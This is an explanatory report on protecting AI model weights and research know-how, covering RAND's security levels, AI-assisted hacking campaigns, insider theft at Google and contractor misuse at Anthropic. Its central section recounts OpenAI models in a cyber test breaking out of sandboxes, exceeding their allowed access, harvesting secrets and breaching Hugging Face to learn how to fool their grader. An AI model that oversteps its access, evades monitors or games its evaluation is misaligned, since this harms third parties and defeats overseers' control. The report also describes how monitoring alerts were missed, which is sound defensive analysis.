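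An amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding with each of three routes: exploiting old flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, tricking staff, and using passwords that someone has left exposed. A crime syndicate has a better than 80% chance of tricking staff and a good chance of finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Only OC5, the top category of attacker, is likely to manage another eleven routes, six of which involve buildings or people, such as getting a trained agent hired.

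Nine routes score 1 for the first three attacker classes and higher for states. (This is the count in the study's table of scores; the text gives eight and the summary about a dozen.) They include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or radio emissions. A developer that worries only about criminals can mostly ignore these routes.

Each score rates the chance that one operation completes one useful step against an average technology company with basic security, so a 5 doesn't mean that the attacker gets the weights. RAND generally leaves defences against a route out of a security level if the matching attacker class scores only 1 on it. But if ten groups try a route independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since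 fixing a flaw protects against all ten groups, but a route that is unlikely to work for any one attacker may still be a serious risk to the company.

### What each level adds

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it. The staffing and testing requirements come from RAND's detailed benchmarks.

| Level | Security team | Vetting and protection of staff | Testing | Independent layers of defence |
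|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | possibly one person | basic training | yearly internal review | none specified |
| SL2 | qualified people on call at all hours | regular training, fake phishing emails | outside specialists try to break in | none specified |
| SL3 | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | background checks, with screening every six months for people with sensitive access | elite outside team with staff logins and access to the code | 2 |
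| SL4 | about 100, at least ten with experience of state attackers | checks like those for people who work with US nuclear weapons | constant attempts to get weights out | 4 |
| SL5 | adds a team that hunts for zero-days | guards and counterintelligence support for key people | continuous search for unknown flaws | 8 |

SL1 requires little more than using modern tools properly. The developer encrypts its weights, keeps them mainly with an established cloud company, logs who opens them and installs updates within a few weeks. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security products, which would probably add more flaws than they fixed.

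At SL2, the developer follows the industry's best practice everywhere. Weights can no longer be stored on laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, and guards control who enters the data centre. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

SL3 is a much bigger step because the attacker may now be an employee. Nobody can open the weights file directly, so researchers use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run their own code on a machine that limits how much data can leave, or work on an isolated computer in a room where no electronics may go in or out. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the output-limited machine, 50 to use the isolated one, and 20 to copy the weights. At the data centre, every path from the street passes through two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Someone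 checks for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month.

RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) breaks the SL3 rules because it needs full access to the weights. Researchers would have to give up these tools or wait for someone to rebuild them.

At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software for its most important protections. The weights are on physically separate machines, which connect to the outside only through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service couldn't provide this. Phones and laptops aren't allowed near the machines, and the developer holds any change to the code that handles the weights for at least 24 hours so that several people can see it. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the software review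 because they depend on so many other packages. The security team can veto products, and the company vets its investors.

SL5 requires an isolated network for training and for at least some of the research. For serving customers, RAND proposes a device that nobody appears to have built yet. It would resemble a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. The device would hold the weights and answer questions, but could not output the weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. If someone loses the key to encrypted data, the data cannot be recovered. If the service fails, engineers may not break the security rules to restore it.

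RAND says that SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, but only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Some arithmetic supports this caution. If an attacker has an 80% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers are independent, the attacker gets past two layers 64% of the time, four layers 41%, and eight layers 17%. At 50% per layer, the attacker gets past eight layers only 0.4% of the time. The quality of each layer therefore matters more than the number of layers, and both matter only if the layers don't share a dependency like Larkfield's identity service.

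### Money, time and government help

RAND describes the staff and rules each level needs but doesn't give total costs, and its staff numbers don't work well for large companies. A developer with 2,000 employees needs 100 security staff at SL3, which is also the figure for SL4. With 5,000 employees, it needs 250 at SL3. To reach SL4, such a company would mostly need more experienced staff, and people who have defended against state hackers, or been state hackers, are harder to find than funding.

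The biggest drawback of securing weights is probably slower research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it is much less of a risk.

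In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought developers could complete most of the urgent steps within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and starting a programme against insider threats. The hardest measures might take five years. RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before starting the next, but a developer that needs SL5 soon has to start on new hardware and isolated networks before it finishes the lower levels.

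RAND expects that developers will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, for example in naming trustworthy hardware suppliers and advising on tamper-proof enclosures. Counterintelligence agencies could already help with vetting at SL4.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that she helps lead. The task force aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, or by about mid-2028. She thought the world needed it in one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late. Her main technical recommendation was to make systems radically simpler, since complexity gives attackers more to attack.

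Thiergart agrees with RAND that SL5 requires government help, but she doubts that the usual government methods would work. Security clearances take too long, many technical staff at AI companies aren't US citizens, and few top engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. She suggests rewarding companies that reach a high level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. She leaves open whether a developer could run its models for customers at SL5. RAND's answer depends on the device that nobody has built. Without it, SL5 might suit a model that a developer keeps for its own research but would be of little use for a commercial product.

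### Why know-how is harder to contain

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. It could close that gap by stealing the newer methods, without stealing any weights.

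Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories and define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker. They describe what it would take to protect a given idea from a given attacker, but don't say which ideas deserve protection.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights partly because it is so small. A two-terabyte model is roughly a billion times the size of a page of notes, so an alarm that would detect someone copying the model would not detect someone copying the page. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass on a valuable idea. Know-how is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and departing researchers keep what they have learned even if the developer deletes their files.

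This makes less capable attackers matter more. In the 2024 scores, every human intelligence route got a 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, but participants in the 2026 study rated human threats to know-how as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. The difference makes sense because getting someone to copy a guarded file usually takes money, threats or long preparation, while getting a researcher to say too much at a conference may take only a friendly question.

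Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that each person knows only what their work requires. Fewer people then know a whole technique, and fewer devices hold it. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and separates parts of the network. ISL4 and ISL5 could involve isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

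A developer needs to secure its weights to a suitable level before it adds these measures, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. It could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas, but the reverse would make little sense.

A serious objection to compartmentalisation is that strict separation could slow down the work that produces the ideas, because researchers often make progress by hearing about each other's results. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation typical of secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that this conflict between security and productivity is probably worse for know-how than for weights. They doubt that the compromise of separating only the few most valuable ideas would be enough, since important ideas are often so easy to share.

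### How far to trust the experts

Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are rough. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are a "center of mass" of these opinions, not an average.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about state attackers. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, a requirement for exactly four or eight layers is best treated as a convention.

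RAND has a good reason for asking experts instead of counting known attacks. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public, so a count of public attacks would underestimate what states can do. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the scores that matter most.

Later events allow a rough check of the score for distillation, which the experts rated 2 for both OC3 and OC4 in 2024, meaning a 20 to 40% chance. Two years later, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI labs of distilling its models since February. The largest campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It is unclear how much ability the copies gained, but a score of 2 now looks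 too low for a well-funded company. The study marked distillation as a route that could change very quickly.

Putting all attackers on one scale also hides differences between them. OC3 includes both an unhappy researcher who has little beyond access and a gang of ten hackers who lack only access. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same. RAND also mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign and work in secret. A developer whose own government wants the weights would find them much harder to protect.

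It is unclear whether anyone can keep a file secret from a determined state while using it every day. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that nobody could yet do this for a model connected to the internet. Imperfect security is still worth having. If a state can run 100 ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, a developer that can stop the ordinary ones forces the state to use one of its top-priority operations. Thiergart similarly argues that defenders can at least make attacks far more expensive. Such security helps less if frontier weights are already one of the state's top few priorities, which seems quite likely.

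### Cheap skill

RAND's classes assume that skill is scarce, so that an attacker who wants the work of ten experts has to find and pay ten experts. AI has made this assumption much weaker.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking campaigns that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic describes two of the group's several operators as undergraduates, while CyberScoop reports that the two students ran the whole operation. In another case, criminals used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone activist used stolen access to AI models to attack European political parties, and found a previously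 undocumented flaw in website software in the process.

In RAND's 2024 scores, a lone professional had a 20 to 40% chance of finding and using even one zero-day, and only states were likely to have access to large numbers of them. The number matters because, according to RAND, defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against an attacker with 50. The study marked seven attack routes as likely to change very quickly, including password cracking and tricking staff but not zero-days.

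Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was taken. Anthropic says that a year earlier, the activist, the criminals and a state spy would each have needed many skilled operators for campaigns on this scale.

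These cases don't show that every amateur now has the capabilities of a state. One of the undergraduates had already been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, so the group did not get all its skill from AI. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. A possible zero-day is not yet a working attack, although the group confirmed some of its finds in its own lab.

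One of Anthropic's cases also shows that easily acquired attack skills can fail. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of them worked. This is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's account of its own security, and the criminal did steal working AI credentials from another company during the attacks.

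RAND's definitions can still be defended, because they class an operation by what it is comparable to. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, that person counts as OC3, and SL3 is still the right protection. But the labels beside the definitions are out of date, and a developer that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers would now be underprotected.

AI helps more with some routes than with others. Of the 13 routes on which a crime syndicate scores 4 or 5, ten mainly involve software, credentials or suppliers. The other three are planting devices, bribery and extortion. An amateur with a good AI model might manage many of the ten, but the model would help much less with the other three. At OC5, 12 of the 29 likely routes involve isolated data or networks, buildings, or people, and states keep most of their advantage on these routes.

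It therefore makes sense for a developer to choose defences separately for each attack route, rather than choose a whole security level by the type of attacker it fears. Against software attacks, it could plan as if ordinary criminals had the skills of OC4, and adopt SL4's extra layers, simpler devices and specialised hardware early. It could delay vetting its investors until it expects a state to take an interest.

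## The July 2026 breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's production systems. They exploited software flaws, including several zero-days, and used credentials, some of which the owners had left exposed on the internet. Nobody had asked the models to attack either company. The case is a real example of a chain of dependencies, and OpenAI has published unusually exact dates for it.

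The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its products, to measure the most the models could do. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, did some. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never received a correct answer from any of its models. The models rarely gave up on these tasks, and the longer they worked, the more often they went outside the test.

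### One service behind many sandboxes

A model under test acts through a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs the model's commands. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access but still had to install software. OpenAI therefore ran a package service inside its research environment, using a product called Artifactory. The service fetched software libraries from the internet and kept copies for the sandboxes to install. This was a sensible design because the sandboxes never had to contact a public server.

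One weak point was the login. Many workloads shared a single credential for the service, so a login didn't identify the workload behind it. The other was the service's own access, which was much wider than that of the workloads. It could connect to the internet, and it ran on machines from which an intruder could get to other internal systems. Once the models controlled the service, they had its access too:

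- sandbox → package service → internet → Hugging Face
- sandbox → package service → the machines it ran on → research cluster and stored secrets

OpenAI says that what happened along the second chain played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

Larkfield's map has an arrow from the package cache to the training cluster, because the cluster installs libraries from the cache. It has no arrow in the other direction, because training jobs only download. OpenAI's case shows that a compromise can also spread in that direction. If a job on Larkfield's cluster could take over the cache, the cluster's blast radius would grow from two assets to seven, including the build system and the serving fleet. A service that both trusted and untrusted systems use can connect them, even if the company keeps them on separate networks.

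### What the models reached

The table lists what OpenAI found that the models had reached or changed.

| | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | administrator control of the package service and a research cluster | commands run on 41 production servers, with full control of at least one |
| Credentials | 956 stored secrets, including the package service's master keys and credentials for the security monitoring tool | credentials for cloud accounts, databases, the company's private network, code repositories and staff messaging |
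| Code and data | no effect on customer data | four private code repositories, limited internal data and some private test datasets |
| Changes | 22 new administrator accounts, and one trusted file in the package store replaced | an edit to one private code repository, which never went into use |

At Hugging Face, the models went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A week after publishing its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) updated it to add that the models had also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

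Hugging Face supplies much of the AI industry, so a change to the models it hosts could have spread to many other companies. In its notice of 16 July, the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean.

The monitoring tool's credentials are an example of a dependency that is easy to miss. OpenAI relied on the tool to raise the alarm, but the credentials were in a store that the intruders could read. OpenAI doesn't report that the models used them to interfere with the tool, but an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to try.

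### What a current map would have shown

On 26 May, models first used the package service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed that models had internet access they weren't supposed to have. An up-to-date dependency map would have shown the path from the sandboxes through the package service to the internet, and OpenAI could then have rechecked every workload whose safety depended on being offline. But the observation didn't reach the people who led the response in July. A map only helps if a researcher who notices something odd knows who maintains the map. OpenAI has since acknowledged that odd model behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

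On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to move around the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The models had gained administrator rights over the service the day before. With a map, the staff would have seen that the service was a hub shared by many workloads, and that this was the second warning in about a month about the same arrow on it. Pausing one evaluation would have caused little disruption, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified it.

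Heavy use by the models knocked out the package service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone had compromised it at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the models' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, with the shared credential removed from new workloads. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the models regained internet access a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

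OpenAI had repaired a flaw and removed a credential, but both chains remained. The sandboxes could still reach the service, and the service could still reach the internet. A map would have shown this, because fixing a known flaw makes an arrow harder to use but doesn't remove it. The map would also have prompted OpenAI to ask an integrity question, namely which systems had installed software from the service while the intruders controlled it. This question became more pressing on 9 July, when the models replaced the trusted file listed above. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

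At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving the package service's credentials. The models read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and got full control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI therefore came after the alert. With a dependency map, the responders could have seen at 12:03 which machines and secrets could be reached through the package service, and so which connections to cut first.

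Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

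Most companies map their dependencies to find out who could harm them, but OpenAI also needed to map the companies that its own systems could harm. Hugging Face's notice described an autonomous AI system, apparently built on tools for security research, that worked from many short-lived sandboxes. Anyone at OpenAI who read the notice and knew that the company's systems could reach the internet would have had a reason on 16 July to check its logs. This is easier to say in hindsight, since OpenAI wasn't the only organisation testing models in this way.

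All three automated alerts came at a weekend, and most of the intrusion at Hugging Face happened at a weekend too. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the timing affected its response, but a dependency map is most useful to on-call staff who know only part of the system. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The response and its cost

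On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster and its database and storage. It first cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes, and later removed the package service from that environment. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

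The company then moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them (encrypting them under new keys so that the old ones no longer work). On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little use. Finding it took six extra days, even with the whole company's attention on the problem. A developer with an up-to-date list of its checkpoints would have found it on the first day.

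Other changes were more permanent. OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, with alarms for unusually large transfers. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Separate controls at the sandbox and at the cluster now enforce this, and a compromised service should not be able to change the limits on its own network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people and programs keep even when they don't need it. These changes would remove arrows from a dependency map.

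According to the same statement, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this late stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI paused it partly because of the breach and partly because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. When OpenAI published its technical report in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was delaying Astra's release.

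OpenAI has not given a total cost in dollars. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) guessed that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lasting expense is probably monitoring. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitors to check the model's reasoning and actions in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on computing for such work, monitoring would add about $20 million, more than the highest guess for the investigation's computing power.

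Under the new rules, when one of the most serious alerts fires, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being called that it is a false alarm. If they had treated the 12:03 alert on 19 July this way, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, roughly two hours before the models read the secrets. The drawback is that staff will sometimes stop good experiments over false alarms, and if that happens often, they will be tempted to look for reasons to dismiss alerts.

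### Whether the weights were exposed

In its technical report, OpenAI doesn't claim that anyone copied weights, and nothing in the timeline suggests that the models tried to. But OpenAI also doesn't say whether the weights were accessible. It says the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, but gives no such assurance about weights.

The compromised cluster may well have held no model weights. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as one that supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments, and a model can run on different machines from the sandbox that runs its commands.

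The stolen secrets, however, suggest that weights may have been within reach. OpenAI names only a few of the 956 and doesn't say what the rest opened. The models also obtained credentials for the service that manages access to OpenAI's cloud systems, and for the platform that automatically builds and tests code in the sandbox environment. At Larkfield, control of the identity service or the build system leads to readable weights. If one of OpenAI's secrets opened a checkpoint store and another could decrypt its contents, the models could have read weights, whether or not they looked for them.

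Outsiders probably can't tell whether OpenAI rekeyed the checkpoints of the prototype's family because it feared that someone had the old keys. It had another obvious reason, which was to keep its own researchers from running a model that had just attacked another company. If it had feared a general exposure of its keys, it would presumably have rekeyed its other models as well, and it doesn't report doing so. However, OpenAI does list tighter control of access to weights among its changes, partly because of Astra. It could settle the question by stating whether any of the stolen credentials gave access to stored weights.

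### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Axios wrote that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" to let such a model run for days without human monitoring, though he gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing the incident quickly once it knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stressed that OpenAI's own staff had seen models reach the internet as early as late May.

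OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the summary it published the same day says they "should" have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the models' earlier activity or understand its significance. It has promised clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

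The explanation fits the decision on 27 June better than the decision to resume testing on 7 July. In June, the on-call staff had a single alert and apparently knew nothing of what colleagues had seen in May, so their decision was wrong but understandable. The July decision is much harder to defend, because responders knew by then that workloads under test had taken over a service that many other workloads relied on, and they restarted the same kind of test after two days.

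OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since similar monitors were already running on other work in July but didn't cover these evaluations. But OpenAI has used what it learned from this incident to improve its detection methods, so the incident is a fairly easy test of those methods.

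Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes all the early warnings and 19 July, when the models reached the stored secrets. For those dates, the public has only OpenAI's version, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its main findings. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their models to do and what the models did.

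State governments are also investigating, with powers that journalists lack. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama had sent a subpoena. Delaware followed with an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, California sued. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026), and the state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These cases may reveal more about what the secrets gave access to. They may also make OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about what the company discloses voluntarily, and duties to report incidents may not cover a model that a company never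 releases.

### What an accident says about a thief

METR and Redwood concluded that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade. The models weren't looking for weights, so the fact that they took none is almost no evidence of how well the weights were protected.

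A thief's chance of success can be split into three parts, much as in Larkfield's sums:

P(theft) = P(getting inside) × P(reaching the weights from there) × P(copying them out)

The incident provides little evidence about the first part, because OpenAI put the models inside its network and gave them the ability to run code, a lot of computing power and many attempts. A criminal group would have to get that far by itself, though a dishonest employee or a malicious software library might start with similar access.

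The breach provides more evidence about the second part than about the other two, because the models' actions showed that a workload OpenAI believed to be isolated could gain administrator access and reach hundreds of secrets. If a developer with a similar setup had put this part at 20% and raised it to 60% after reading OpenAI's report, its estimate of the chance of theft would triple, whatever numbers it used for the other two parts. Even for this part, the evidence is indirect, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how close the secrets would have brought an attacker to the weights.

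The third part is almost untested, because stealing a two-terabyte model would have meant moving far more data than the models are known to have moved. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives in its timeline was 731 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times that size.

In some ways a deliberate thief would be more dangerous. The models crashed the package service and set off alerts, and they put less effort into avoiding people than into avoiding automated checks. OpenAI still took 22 days from the alert of 27 June to begin shutting the evaluation down. A thief who knew what they wanted could have gone straight to the checkpoint store and stopped there. OpenAI expects criminals and states to use groups of AI agents in this way, and to do it better than its models did by accident.

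OpenAI also supervised the evaluation environment less closely than its products, so the incident can't show how secure the machines that serve customers are. The problem doesn't seem unique to OpenAI. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that models of theirs had hacked real systems during testing.

A developer that wants to protect its weights should copy OpenAI's remedies selectively. OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. These measures may prevent another accident, but they would not stop a thief, who would use a different model or none. Removing shared services, narrowing outbound access and keeping checkpoints in fewer places would help against both accidents and theft.

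## Employees, contractors and spies

OpenAI's models began their July intrusion from inside the company's network, where they had permission to run code. Every engineer at an AI developer has much the same access. Because insiders are already in the network, they succeed if they can reach something valuable and get it out before anyone notices.

Larkfield's map shows an engineer only as a laptop. A fuller map would also show the engineer, with an arrow to the laptop. Other arrows would lead to the engineer from anyone who could turn him or her against the company, such as a second employer, a blackmailer or a government with a hold over the engineer's family. A developer can't see most of these influences, and new ones appear after it has hired someone. Suppliers' staff would add many more people to the map, most of whom the developer has never met.

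### The engineer who copied 1,000 files

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

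The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets covered model weights. The know-how Ding took could help a rival build a better data centre, but the rival would still have to train a model.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. That November, he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned Google's computing platform, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

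Google had many of the controls that security guides recommend. Ding got round them with very little technical skill.

| Google's control | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| Software that monitored and logged certain transfers | copied text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those |
| Sensitive documents open only to staff whose work involved them | used the access his job gave him |
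| Badge readers at the doors | asked a colleague to scan his badge while he was in China |
| A contract that banned conflicting outside work | told Google about neither company |
| A signed statement that he had deleted his copies | signed it and kept the files |

Google first detected Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. That same day, he signed the deletion statement and his colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office in California. According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after promising that he no longer had them.

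On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the date on his one-way ticket to Beijing.

Google's logs already contained the evidence, and its monitoring produced a useful alert in early December, but Google didn't discover the earlier uploads until three weeks after the interview. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they treated an alert as a single odd event. Developers can easily avoid this. When investigators find that someone has moved one confidential file, they should search everything that person has moved before they accept an explanation.

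Ding's method of pasting material into a notes app would not have worked for a two-terabyte file of model weights. Copying that file over the same 346 days would mean taking nearly six gigabytes a day, compared with about three documents a day in Ding's case. That is much easier to notice, though an engineer who handles large files all day might still go undetected. The model would also be almost a year old by the time the thief had all of it.

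### A theft without a proven state

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing.

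Prosecutors had pointed to slides in which Ding cited China's AI policies, and to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. This was fairly weak evidence of working for a state, since anyone raising money for an AI company in China has reason to quote national policy. In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

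The law allowed up to ten years in prison for each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. The restitution is only slightly more than a year's pay at the salary Rongshu had offered him. Sentences like this are unlikely to deter someone who thinks a frontier model's weights would sell for millions.

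In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five companies connected to him: Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, which had backed Zhisuan, and three MiraclePlus affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions do not contradict the judge, because the law behind them covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government is involved.

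### Contractors with a key

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors were using its models for non-work purposes. They had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a secret code that a program sends with each request to prove it may use a service. One of the models they used was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report Anthropic published in August. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. If "several weeks" means three, the contractors had about 500 hours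 of access before Anthropic knew, so earlier detection could have prevented most of the misuse, while a faster response would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic reported that nobody took weights or reached customer data. An API key lets someone send questions to a model but doesn't authorize them to log in to the servers that hold its weights. The contractors therefore lost access to the model when Anthropic closed the route, and could have kept at most its answers.

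This separation holds only if the system that contractors use has no privileged connection to the machines that hold the weights. If it could log in to the serving fleet, for instance to change settings, an attacker might be able to use a similar flaw to reach the weights.

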